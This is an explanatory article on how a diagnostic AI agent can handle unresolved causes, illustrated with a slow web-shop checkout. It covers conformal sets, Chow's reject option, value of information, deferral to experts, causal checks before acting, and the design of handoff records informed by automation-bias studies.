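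The order of the hypotheses within an incident may have been more useful. One engineer accepted at least one hypothesis in nine incidents, and the top hypothesis was acceptable in seven of them. A random order would have put an acceptable one first in about five. For the other engineer, who was stricter, the order was no better than random. In five of the 12 incidents, the engineers disagreed about whether the system had found the fault, so 12 incidents are too few to settle how good the ranking is.

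Ranking explanations by how many analysts reached them also lowered the rank of a correct one. A truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit near a steep drop, and the person who reported the incident blamed the speed control. One analyst worked out that the extra speed had switched off the software's search for dangerous ground, which was the fault the engineers had fixed. No other analyst found this, so the system ranked the explanation third.

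Seegers and colleagues conclude that their ranking orders the possible causes of an incident but does not give the probability that a cause is right. To turn the scores into probabilities, they would need to compare the scores with the outcomes of many more incidents. Until then, an engineer can use the ranking to decide which cause to check first, but not as a reason to skip the check.

### A set of causes with guaranteed coverage

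Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single one. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, and past cases determine how large the set must be.

Suppose the shop wants 90% coverage and has 19 past incidents whose causes it knows. For each one, it looks up the probability the agent gave to the true cause and subtracts it from 1. A large result means the agent was badly surprised. The shop sorts the 19 results and takes the 18th smallest, because 18 is 90% of 19 + 1. Suppose that result is 0.65, from an incident where the agent gave the true cause only 35%. From now on, the set includes every cause with a probability of at least 35%:

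| Situation | Probabilities | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Only slow queries observed | Release 60%, array 40% | Release, array |
| Stock control also checked and normal | Release 93%, array 7% | Release |
| Only slow queries observed, backup job added to the list | Release 48%, array 32%, backup job 20% | Release |

If today's incident is of the same kind as the other 19, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions when all the results are ranked from smallest to largest. So it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the earlier results, in which case the set contains the true cause. This holds even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor agent will need larger sets.

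The condition is that the incidents are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and any of them could equally well have been today's. A new database or a new version of the agent can break it. Lin and colleagues point out that the steps within an agent's run also break it, because each step depends on the ones before. The shop can avoid this last problem by treating each complete investigation as one case.

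The 90% is also an average over all incidents, so coverage can be lower for some kinds of incident. In the last row of the table, the set contains only the release, which is the cause less than half the time. Suppose ten of every hundred incidents are like this and the set contains the true cause in five of them. Overall coverage is still 90% if the set contains the true cause in 85 of the other 90. A set with only one cause in it therefore doesn't mean that the evidence has ruled out the array.

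A set with two members is just as easy to misread. The set "release, array" means only that both causes passed the 35% threshold. One may still be more likely than the other, the evidence may not be tied, and a further check might separate them. An engineer can use a conformal set to see which causes to keep in mind, but the agent still has to compare the likelihood ratios to establish a tie. The set can contain only causes on the agent's list, so the shop must count past incidents with unlisted causes as misses when it calculates the threshold.

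### Abstaining on one finding at a time

A system may be able to settle only part of a case. For example, one chest X-ray can show several conditions. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, trained an image-recognition network to look for four findings: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs and consolidation, where material fills the air spaces. The network gives each finding a probability, and the system treats a finding as uncertain if its entropy is above a threshold, which happens when the probability is close to 50%.

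The original rule accepted an image if the network was confident about at least one of the four findings. So if the network was confident that the heart was not enlarged, the system accepted the image even if the network was unsure about consolidation.

When this version abstained and handed over cases, its answers on the rest did not always improve. On one set of images, from the US National Institutes of Health, AUROC for an enlarged heart rose from 0.69 to 0.71 after the system set aside 25% of the cases. For consolidation, it fell from 0.73 to 0.68 after the system set aside 43%.

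In a revised version of the study, the system abstains on each finding separately, so it can report on the heart and leave consolidation to a radiologist. *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (ApartsinProjects, 2026), the project's own summary, gives results for when the system answers 70% of the time and leaves the other 30% to radiologists. On the same set of images, balanced accuracy, which weights images with and without a finding equally, rose by 4 to 9 percentage points for the four findings. The benefit also appeared on two other collections of X-rays. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026), a news report on what appears to be the published version, gives a gain of 7 to 9 points and a 25–36% reduction in errors.

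The same approach suits the slow checkout. The agent can state that the database queries are slow, because it has measured them, and abstain only on whether the release or the array made them slow. But it should not use an entropy threshold to decide when to abstain. If 95% of such incidents at a shop came from releases, entropy would be low and the agent would name the release, even though it had found no evidence to distinguish the release from a failing array.

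## Deciding whether to recommend, keep testing or escalate

Even if there is a 60% chance that the release is at fault, the shop's best action still depends on how much a wrong repair would cost, how much it would cost to involve an engineer, and whether another check is worth running.

### Chow's reject option

Engineers who built machines to read printed characters faced a similar choice in the 1950s. A machine could guess at a smudged character or reject it. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, gave errors and rejections weights that reflected their consequences, then looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow developed the idea further in 1970, and researchers now call the result Chow's rule. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it for any table of losses. Applied to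 diagnosis, it is:

escalate if the smallest expected loss of any repair > the cost of escalating

expected loss of a repair = sum over the causes of P(cause) × loss(repair, cause)

Escalation is another action the agent can take, with its own loss. The agent minimizes its average loss over many incidents by taking the action with the lowest expected loss in each one. It therefore escalates exactly when every repair has a higher expected loss than escalation.

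Suppose the shop measures its losses in hundreds of dollars, counting only what a decision adds to the cost of the incident itself. If the array is failing (cause B), undoing the release removes the new features and leaves the checkout slow. If the release caused the slowdown (cause A), moving the database closes the shop for hours without fixing the slowdown.

| Action | Loss if A (release) | Loss if B (array) | Expected loss with A at 60% |
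|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the release | 0 | 30 | 0.4 × 30 = 12 |
| Move the database | 100 | 0 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 |
| Escalate | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent should escalate, though only by a small margin. It should recommend undoing the release if the probability of A is above 67%, and moving the database if the probability of B is above 90%. Both thresholds come from the same formula:

threshold = 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of a wrong repair)

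DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the agent's confidence is calibrated. The agent doesn't need an exact probability, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). An agent that can only narrow the probability of A to between 30% and 60% should still escalate, since no figure in that range justifies either repair.

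If the loss from escalating were above about 23, the agent should never escalate, because one of the two repairs would always have a lower expected loss. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, gives the simplest version of this limit. When there are two possible answers and every error has a loss of 1, rejecting a case is only worthwhile if its loss is below 0.5, the average loss from a random guess.

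The costs are often rough estimates. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on online content moderation, estimates the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose. It puts the cost of a human review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so a review pays for itself only when the system's answer has less than a 36% chance of being right.

A shop may be unable to measure an engineer's interrupted evening and lost sales in the same unit. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives. The shop can set the highest average loss it will accept from the agent's recommendations and have the agent handle as many incidents as it can within that limit. Or it can set the share of incidents the agent must handle and minimise the losses on those. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on expected loss.

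Language models do not apply such a rule reliably on their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was for such cases. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The threshold, meaning the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so often that its fitted threshold was above 100%.

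When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, GPT-5-mini chose the action with the lower expected penalty in 64.7% of cases. This rose to 87.1% when the prompt stated the penalties and the model had more room to reason. A smaller model trained to write out the calculation was right in every case except one borderline one. When the researchers stopped supplying the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The calculation is easy to teach or to leave to an ordinary program, but it still needs a sound probability as input.

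### What a check is worth

Chow's rule leaves out the option of running another check. To include it, the agent works out what it would do after each possible result. Suppose reading the disk-latency sensor costs 2, and use the probabilities from the earlier calculation of information gain:

| Disk latency | Probability | Undo the release | Move the database | Escalate | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
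| High | 0.42 | 25.7 | 14.3 | 10 | Escalate |
| Low | 0.58 | 2.1 | 93.1 | 10 | Undo the release |

The expected loss of checking first is 0.42 × 10 + 0.58 × 2.1 + 2, or about 7.4. This is less than the loss of 10 from escalating immediately, so the agent should read the sensor. If the sensor is offline, the agent should escalate.

After a high reading, the array is 86% likely to be at fault, but the agent escalates because moving the database by mistake would be so expensive. The check is still worthwhile because a low reading makes it safe to undo the release. It cuts the expected loss from 10 to 5.4, not counting its own cost, so the shop should be willing to pay up to 4.6 for it.

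Decision theorists call that 4.6 the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the same calculation to decide when an agent should ask its user a question:

net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of asking

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, provided that value is positive. The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold that developers have to tune for each task. Dong and colleagues compared their method with such tuned alternatives on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. In their tests, however, an agent with no worthwhile question left always committed to an action. A diagnostic agent also needs escalation as one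 of its available actions.

A check's value can differ greatly from its information gain. After a low disk reading, looking at stock control's response times would give the agent another 0.15 bits on average, as calculated earlier. But it would lower the expected loss only from 2.1 to 1.8, so it isn't worth doing when the check itself adds 2 to the loss. After a high reading, the same check would lower the expected loss from 10 to 3.6.

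### When a tie does not matter

A tie between causes matters to the decision only if the causes require different actions. Suppose the release introduced two new queries and the agent cannot tell which is slow. Undoing the release removes both, so the shop does not need to know which one was at fault. Developers can find out the next day, before they release the code again. Similarly, a failing disk and a failing disk controller both require moving the database.

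*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this distinction to test whether agents ask people for the right information. The agent receives a planning task with some facts missing and can question a simulated person who knows them. A program calculates how much each missing fact could change the best plan. The test also includes control facts that leave the plan unchanged, so an agent can't do well just by asking about everything.

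Chow's rule can also favour a repair when the evidence does not separate the causes at all. At a shop where 95% of such incidents come from releases, undoing the release has an expected loss of only 1.5. The agent should recommend undoing it on those grounds, but still report the cause as open because it has no evidence that the release caused the slowdown.

### Holding measures, reversible repairs and delay

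A holding measure is a limited action that reduces harm whichever candidate cause is true. For example, the shop might switch to a simplified checkout page that makes far fewer database queries. Suppose this results in a loss of 6 under either cause. If the disk sensor is offline, the agent can recommend the simplified page without knowing the cause, because escalating immediately would result in a loss of 10. If the sensor works, the agent should read it first and recommend the simplified page only after a high reading, which gives an expected loss of 5.7.

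The figure of 6 must include the work an engineer will still have to do the next morning to find and repair the fault. If it covered only the first evening, the agent would be comparing a repair with a delay, and delaying would nearly always look better.

Losses also depend on whether people can reverse an action. If engineers undo the release, watch the checkout for ten minutes and put the release back if nothing improves, the loss from a mistaken attempt might be 12 instead of 30. The expected loss would then be 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, well below the loss from escalating. The attempt also helps distinguish A from B, because the checkout should recover under A and stay slow under B. The result can mislead, though, since undoing a release usually restarts the service, and a restart can speed up a program for unrelated reasons. The restart can also erase evidence held in memory, so the agent should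 save that evidence first. Moving a database is much harder to reverse, which is one reason for its loss of 100.

The expected loss of checking first also includes what the shop loses while the agent waits. If the slow checkout adds 0.2 to the loss each minute, a disk reading that takes ten minutes adds 2. One that takes half an hour adds 6, which raises the expected loss of checking first to 11.4, so the agent should escalate at once.

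Delay can also make escalation the worse choice. If the only engineer on duty is busy and escalating has a loss of 14, undoing the release, with a loss of 12, becomes the best action when the sensor is offline. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how the threshold should change with the number of cases already waiting for a person.

### When the probabilities are unreliable

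These calculations can be badly wrong if the probabilities are inaccurate. The agent in the earlier calibration example was right in only 80% of the cases where it stated 95% confidence. If it states 95% confidence that the array is failing, moving the database appears to have an expected loss of 5, but the actual expected loss is 20, twice the loss from escalating.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule is unsuitable for confidence scores estimated from data, because those scores contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. A shop with enough past incidents could similarly choose, for each repair, the threshold that would have minimized actual losses.

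When there are few past incidents, the agent can use a cautious estimate of its own accuracy. Suppose it has been right in nine of the ten reviewed cases where it reported a certain level of confidence. The 95% lower bound on its accuracy is 61%, below the 67% needed to recommend undoing the release. If it had been right in 45 of 50 cases, also 90%, the lower bound would be 80% and the agent could recommend undoing the release.

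Saketos and colleagues base their method on a lower bound of this kind. In their setting, the system learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the case to an expert. If it becomes overconfident and stops sending cases of a certain type, it no longer receives the corrections that would reveal the mistake. A lower bound makes the system escalate more at first, while it has little evidence of its accuracy.

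If the agent has no trustworthy probabilities, it can compare worst cases:

| Action | Worst loss with no probabilities | Worst expected loss, A between 30% and 60% | Worst expected loss after a low disk reading, A between 79% and 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the release | 30 | 21 | 6 |
| Move the database | 100 | 60 | 93 |
| Escalate | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the agent follows the second column, it escalates until a check completely rules out one of the causes. That is too cautious for most incidents, because few checks are so conclusive. Taking the worst case over a range of probabilities lets the agent act on less conclusive evidence, so after a low disk reading it can recommend undoing the release. A holding measure with the same loss under every cause is useful because its expected loss doesn't depend on the probabilities.

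### Whether the person would do better

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to every rejected case, but a person still has to decide those cases and can be wrong. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) propose an alternative called learning to defer. They train a model to minimise the losses of the whole system, including those from people's mistakes on the cases it passes to them. They prove that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

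Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is often wrong about tumours without pigment. If a doctor can run extra tests on those patients, the model should refer them to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising such tumours, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the rule for the case where all errors cost the same. The model should defer when its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. If asking the expert has its own cost, the expert has to be better by enough to cover it. For the slow checkout, the full comparison is:

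cost of escalating = cost of the engineer's time and the delay + expected loss of the engineer's decision

Suppose the time and delay of escalating add 8 to the expected loss. A storage engineer who can log in to the array will nearly always find the fault, so mistakes add perhaps 2 more, which gives the total of 10 used so far. If the engineer on duty can see only the same query graphs as the agent, the best decision is still to undo the release, at an expected loss of 12. Escalating then brings the total expected loss to 20, so the agent would do better to recommend undoing the release without escalating.

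Escalation is therefore worth its cost only if the person can contribute something the agent lacks. This can be:

- a new test, such as the array's own diagnostics
- context, such as knowing that a technician replaced two of the disks last week
- authority, for example to undo the release as an experiment or to accept a risk on the shop's behalf

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes escalating to a more capable model. This can help when the first model has misread its evidence, but it doesn't resolve a structural ambiguity unless the second model also has more access.

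There is evidence that experts use information an algorithm lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess these patients with a risk score calculated from nine recorded facts. The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups whose nine facts were identical, so no algorithm limited to those facts could tell the patients within a group apart. Doctors can also examine a patient and notice things that never enter the record. The results suggested that they could distinguish between patients in the same group, because their decisions about whom to admit were still related to who later suffered harm.

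Most of the groups contained only a few patients, so the comparison could not show which individuals benefited from a doctor's judgement. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) considers the opposite result, where experts add nothing to the recorded data and an organisation might automate the task or limit how often people can override the algorithm. A shop could review its past escalations in the same way to check how often the engineer used a measurement or fact that the agent did not have.

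CoDoC, a system developed by Google researchers, decides for each medical image whether to rely on an AI model's reading or defer to clinicians. It learns this from past cases that include the model's confidence, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that, on a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%, with no change in the share of cancers missed. In tests on tuberculosis, it reduced false positives for three of five commercial AI models. These were simulations on stored data, not trials in working clinics.

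More recent methods don't need labelled cases before they start. The system from Saketos and colleagues, for example, learns from expert reviews while it operates. When reviews were slow, it made better decisions than a version that ignored the queue of cases awaiting review, in tests on mathematics and medical exam questions. However, the system treats the expert as always right. This is reasonable for exam questions with known answers, but not when an engineer is looking at the same ambiguous graphs as the agent.

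### Checking what a repair would do

The table of losses assumes the shop knows what each repair would achieve under each cause, but records of past repairs can be misleading. Suppose engineers usually undid releases late in the evening, just before traffic fell. The checkout would have sped up anyway, so the records would make undoing a release look more effective than it is. Statisticians call this confounding, because the time of day influenced both the engineers' decision and the result.

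Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, describes a program that looks for this problem before an agent changes anything. It starts from a causal graph that people have supplied and checks whether the effect of the proposed action is identifiable from past data. It then returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Execute | The effect is identifiable, a cautious estimate of the benefit is high enough, and the action's cost is within the limit |
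| Reject | The effect is identifiable, but the cautious estimate is too low or the cost too high |
| Experiment | The effect is not identifiable, but the action is cheap and reversible |
| Abstain | The effect is not identifiable, and the action is expensive or irreversible |

In Rovai's example, an agent proposes adding an index, a structure that speeds up searches, to a database table. The numbers of queries and writes affect both whether engineers add an index and how fast the table responds. The graph shows no hidden factor that affects both, so CIVeX can estimate the index's effect by adjusting for the two numbers. It estimates that the index would save 3.10 milliseconds, with a 95% lower bound of 2.85. The lower bound is above zero and the cost is within the limit, so the verdict is to execute.

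If the graph included a hidden factor that influenced both the decision to add an index and the response time, the past data could not determine the index's effect on response time. CIVeX would then call for an experiment if the index took few resources to add and was easy to remove. Otherwise it would abstain.

Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated decisions about databases, servers and similar systems. In 840 of them, a strong hidden factor made helpful actions look harmful and harmful ones look helpful. The results for this harder set were:

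| Method | Harmful actions executed, share of all cases | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| CIVeX | 0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning step by step | 1.0% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning step by step | 0% | 65.2% |
| Always abstain | 0% | 45.5% |
| PolicyGate, a rule that ignores the causal graph | 28.3% | 24.0% |

In the other 1,050 cases, where confounding was moderate, CIVeX also executed no harmful action. Its accuracy there was 79.9%, compared with 100% for PolicyGate, because caution lowers accuracy when the past data happen to be a good guide.

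On the harder set, CIVeX did better than a program that refused every action, but this advantage disappeared when Rovai replaced the "experiment" verdict with "abstain". The simulation made experiments unrealistically easy by supplying data from an ideal randomised trial. A real shop would have to run the trial, and the result might still be unclear.

CIVeX guarantees at most a 5% chance of executing a harmful action, but only if the causal graph is correct and the statistical estimates are sound. Rovai tested one kind of graph error by marking some measured factors as hidden. This error makes CIVeX more cautious, so it approved fewer helpful actions and still executed no harmful ones. The dangerous error is leaving a hidden factor out of the graph, because CIVeX would then treat a misleading estimate as reliable.

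Comparing estimates from several methods doesn't remove this danger. *F-DACE* (Dey, 2026) describes a system for retailers that estimates the effect of a price cut or promotion in three ways and abstains if the estimates conflict or fail certain tests. In 180 simulations it made 31 false recommendations, about half as many as either of two single methods. In 30 of those 31 cases, all three estimates were wrong because they omitted the same unmeasured factor. When an agent recommends a repair because it worked before, it should therefore list the factors it allowed for, so that an engineer who knows about the evening traffic can point out what is missing.

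## Handing the undecided case to a person

When the agent escalates the slow checkout, the engineer who takes over has not followed the investigation, so they receive a handoff record that lists the surviving causes, the evidence on each, what is missing and what they must decide. A good record lets the engineer go straight to the measurement the agent could not make, when they would otherwise probably start by opening the same query graphs.

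### A record for the slow checkout

In a real record, the monitors named in this example would be links to the data.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Established | Checkout has taken 4 to 6 seconds since 14:05, up from under 1 (web monitor, 13:00–15:00). Database queries are far slower than usual (database monitor, same hours). |
| Causes still open | A: a slow query in the 09:30 release. B: a failing storage array. Possibly both, or a cause not listed here. |
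| Evidence on A | For: slow checkout, slow queries. Against: none found. Unexplained: why the trouble began hours after the release. |
| Evidence on B | For: slow checkout, slow queries. Against: none found. Unexplained: why the trouble began at 14:05. |
| Why the cause is undecided | Either cause would produce both readings, so neither reading favours A or B. |
| Checks tried | Other graphs of query times: all slow, as both causes predict. |
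| Checks not possible | Disk latency: sensor offline. Stock control's response times: no permission. Undoing the release: no permission. Stress test of the array: could destroy a failing disk. Array self-test: takes nine hours and needs a storage engineer's approval. |
| Check that would decide | Stock control's response times. Stock control uses the same array but not the new release, so slow points to B and normal points to A. |
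| Holding measure | Simplified checkout page, switched on by the shift manager at 15:05. It makes fewer database queries but repairs nothing. |
| Decision needed | Storage engineer on duty, by 09:00 tomorrow: read stock control, then undo the release or move the database. Sooner if the simplified page slows down. |
| Past incidents | Releases caused six in ten incidents of this kind and the array four in ten. Today's evidence has not changed these figures. |

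The first row contains only what the agent measured, so an engineer who rejects both causes can still use it. The table gives a reason beside each impossible check because that reason can stop applying. A nine-hour self-test was too long while customers were waiting, but with the simplified page in place, a test that starts this afternoon would finish before the deadline.

The alternative is a message such as "low confidence, please review". An engineer cannot tell from this whether two causes fit equally well, two strong results conflict, or the agent could not open the logs. The engineer also doesn't learn that reading stock control's response times would probably settle the matter.

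Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that an agent that stops should name the condition it could not meet. If it hands the case to a person, it should also explain what it tried and what the person has to decide. They measured how often models named the condition in simulated personnel and server tasks where the agent lacked information, confirmation or approval. With no instructions about pausing, Claude Opus 4.6 named it in about 96% of the cases where it stopped, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so in 49%. If a separate program blocks the agent's action because a condition has failed, that program can name the condition instead.

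JustDiag's reports on stalled cases already contain the rival causes, the missing evidence and the recommended checks, but a handoff also needs a recipient and a deadline, and may need an entry that reads "no holding measure available". In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated faults in a chemical plant. In four scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions they evaluated offered a feasible recovery. In such a case, the deadline depends on how long the plant can run before its safety system stops it.

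The software that carries the record must also show that the agent chose to stop. If the incident sits in a queue without a diagnosis, the agent may have abstained, crashed or run out of time. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for work that people and agents share. The format treats abstention and escalation as distinct events, so other software can tell them apart from silence, a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer. Every event goes into a log that participants can add to but not rewrite. If a person changes an agent's output, the log can store the change and the reason, so the shop could later look up which measurement settled the case. CHAP is still a draft, although its developers have published two working implementations.

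### What engineers read

A record can contain everything an engineer needs and still be too long to use. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, studied this problem at Westermo, which tests its network devices every night. When a test fails, engineers search the logs of several devices to find whether the fault is in the product, the test software or the test equipment. The researchers built agents that search the logs and write a report with a root cause, a confidence level, evidence, reasoning steps, next steps, assumptions and limitations.

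Six practitioners rated reports on two real failures and then discussed them for about 80 minutes. They repeatedly called the evidence section one of the most valuable parts. Even when they rejected the proposed cause, the log entries gave them somewhere to start. The next steps also helped, partly because they showed how the agent had interpreted the failure.

The reasoning steps did not help. One participant found them unnatural to read, because people probably could not explain their own reasoning that way either. The participants also found the confidence level hard to interpret, and references to the agent's tools and retrieval limits confused them. They suggested hiding the reasoning, assumptions and limitations at first, and wanted direct links to the logs.

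The agent should report the limits of its search, because they affect whether a missing error counts as evidence. It can state them as facts about the data, such as "disk errors checked from 14:00 to 14:20 only", without describing its tools.

LeadDev's *Your AI agent just blamed the network team. Now what?* (2026), written by an engineer who builds diagnostic agents, gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends handing over the complete reasoning trail, including every hypothesis and abandoned line of investigation, so nobody has to start over. It also advises against deploying any system that cannot provide that trail.

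An engineer at the start of an incident needs the evidence and the next check, while someone who suspects a mistake, or is deciding whether to give the agent more authority, needs the full trail. A one-page record with a link to the trail serves both. The Westermo study involved only six people, and nobody had independently established the true causes of the two failures, so it shows what the participants found useful but can't show what made them more accurate.

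The participants also worried about plausible mistakes. One said that if a report states that a component looks normal, an engineer might never think to look there. A wrong suggestion could keep influencing the investigation even after the engineer had put the report aside.

### Whether to show the leading guess

That worry applies to the last row of the checkout record, which puts the release ahead of the array. Some researchers would leave the row out because it can anchor the engineer, who would then give the first suggestion too much weight and look less hard at the alternative. The case for keeping it is that someone who has to act without another measurement will be right more often with the 60% than without it.

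Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what people do when they learn that an AI has deferred to them. Wildlife researchers use motion-triggered cameras, and most of the pictures contain no animal. An AI model sorts the pictures and leaves the hardest ones to people. Bondi and colleagues showed 80 of these hard pictures to 198 volunteers, who judged whether an animal was present. Depending on the picture, the volunteers learned that the AI had deferred, saw its prediction, received both pieces of information, or received neither.

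Volunteers were right 58.4% of the time when they received no message and 61.9% when they learned only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that the message made people concentrate harder. Showing volunteers the AI's prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

The prediction did harm because people and the AI tended to find the same pictures difficult. When the AI was right, most volunteers already agreed with it, so its prediction could help only a few. When it was wrong, more volunteers disagreed with it and could be misled. Compared with showing no message, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

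Bondi and colleagues chose the pictures so that the AI was right exactly half the time, no better than chance. Predictions that are right six times in ten might do less damage. The researchers doubt that the result will hold for other tasks and for experts.

A later experiment found that telling clinicians that a model defers to them can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and six with it. One group saw an AI score for every condition. For the other group, the researchers replaced all the wrong scores and a few correct ones with the message "the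 model defers to you".

The results for the conditions on which the AI was wrong or deferred were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments that the wrong scores caused, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. Compared with no AI, the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy could be chance. Clinicians may have read the deferral message as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have given more weight to the conditions whose scores they could see. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who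 had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had. Practice may help, but the experienced group also differed in age and profession.

This is a reason to write out every open cause in the handoff record. If the agent reported "release: possible" and left the array blank, an engineer could easily mistake the blank for a negative result. The record in the example therefore gives both causes the same fields.

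A recommendation can also change how people judge evidence without changing how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people who had no help. Those who only explored the evidence kept roughly the same standard as people who had no help. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but recommendations shifted their standard just as much.

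A lower standard of evidence is not always worse. People without help were very reluctant to accept a theme, and accepting more themes reduces misses but increases false alarms. At the shop, though, moving the database by mistake costs far more than undoing the release by mistake, so an engineer who needs less evidence than usual to blame the array could make an expensive error.

### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

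In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that decision-support systems should often give no recommendation. The argument starts from two common failures, following a system's advice when it is wrong and ignoring it when it is right. Developers hoped that explanations would prevent both failures, but many people pay little attention to them, and the usual explanation only gives reasons for the system's own answer, so someone who favours another answer learns nothing about its merits.

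Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system narrows the options and then gives evidence for and against whichever one the person wants to examine. In Miller's example, a system for diagnosing skin lesions reduces seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then select melanoma and see the evidence for and against that.

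The person can still start with a guess. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The most successful trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An engineer who suspects the release should therefore ask what evidence would show that it did not cause the problem, and the record should make that evidence easy to find.

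Miller intends the method for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where a person is accountable and has time to think. Using it takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

Experiments on the proposal have given mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence on all three price ranges without a prediction. The third group made better decisions than the other two. It followed wrong predictions less often than the first group but departed from correct ones slightly more often.

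The researchers expressed the evidence as a weight, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

weight of evidence = log (P(observation given the cause) / P(observation given any other cause))

If the release and the array are the only causes on the list, the slow queries have a weight of 0 for the release. Finding stock control normal would have a weight of about +2.2, and finding it slow would have a weight of about −2.2. People can compare weights at a glance because weights add, whereas ratios multiply. Each weight should be listed separately, because two strong results that conflict (+2.2 and −2.2) have the same total as two useless ones (0 and 0).

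Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. In this experiment, 375 people estimated how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Their average scores, for which lower is better and a constant answer of 50% gives 0.25, were:

| Help from the AI | Score | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
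| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The differences in score could be due to chance, as each person made only four estimates. Only 63% of the people in the last group opened the evidence every time. Le and colleagues showed people the evidence on every option directly, which may be one reason for their better result. A handoff record should also show the evidence on every cause directly, at least when there are only two or three causes.

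None of these experiments let people take another measurement, which is the main thing the storage engineer can do. In an escalated case, whether a suggestion makes the engineer skip that measurement matters more than whether it changes their opinion. An engineer who reads "probably the release" might undo the release and stop investigating, while one who reads "stock control would tell these apart" will probably look at stock control.

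When the evidence is tied, leaving out a recommendation also loses very little, because the agent's guess would reflect only the base rate. The agent can give that rate in one line. It seems best to put the line last, after the evidence and the check that would decide between the causes, and to state where the figure comes from. If the engineer also has no access to stock control, they can still use the base rate.

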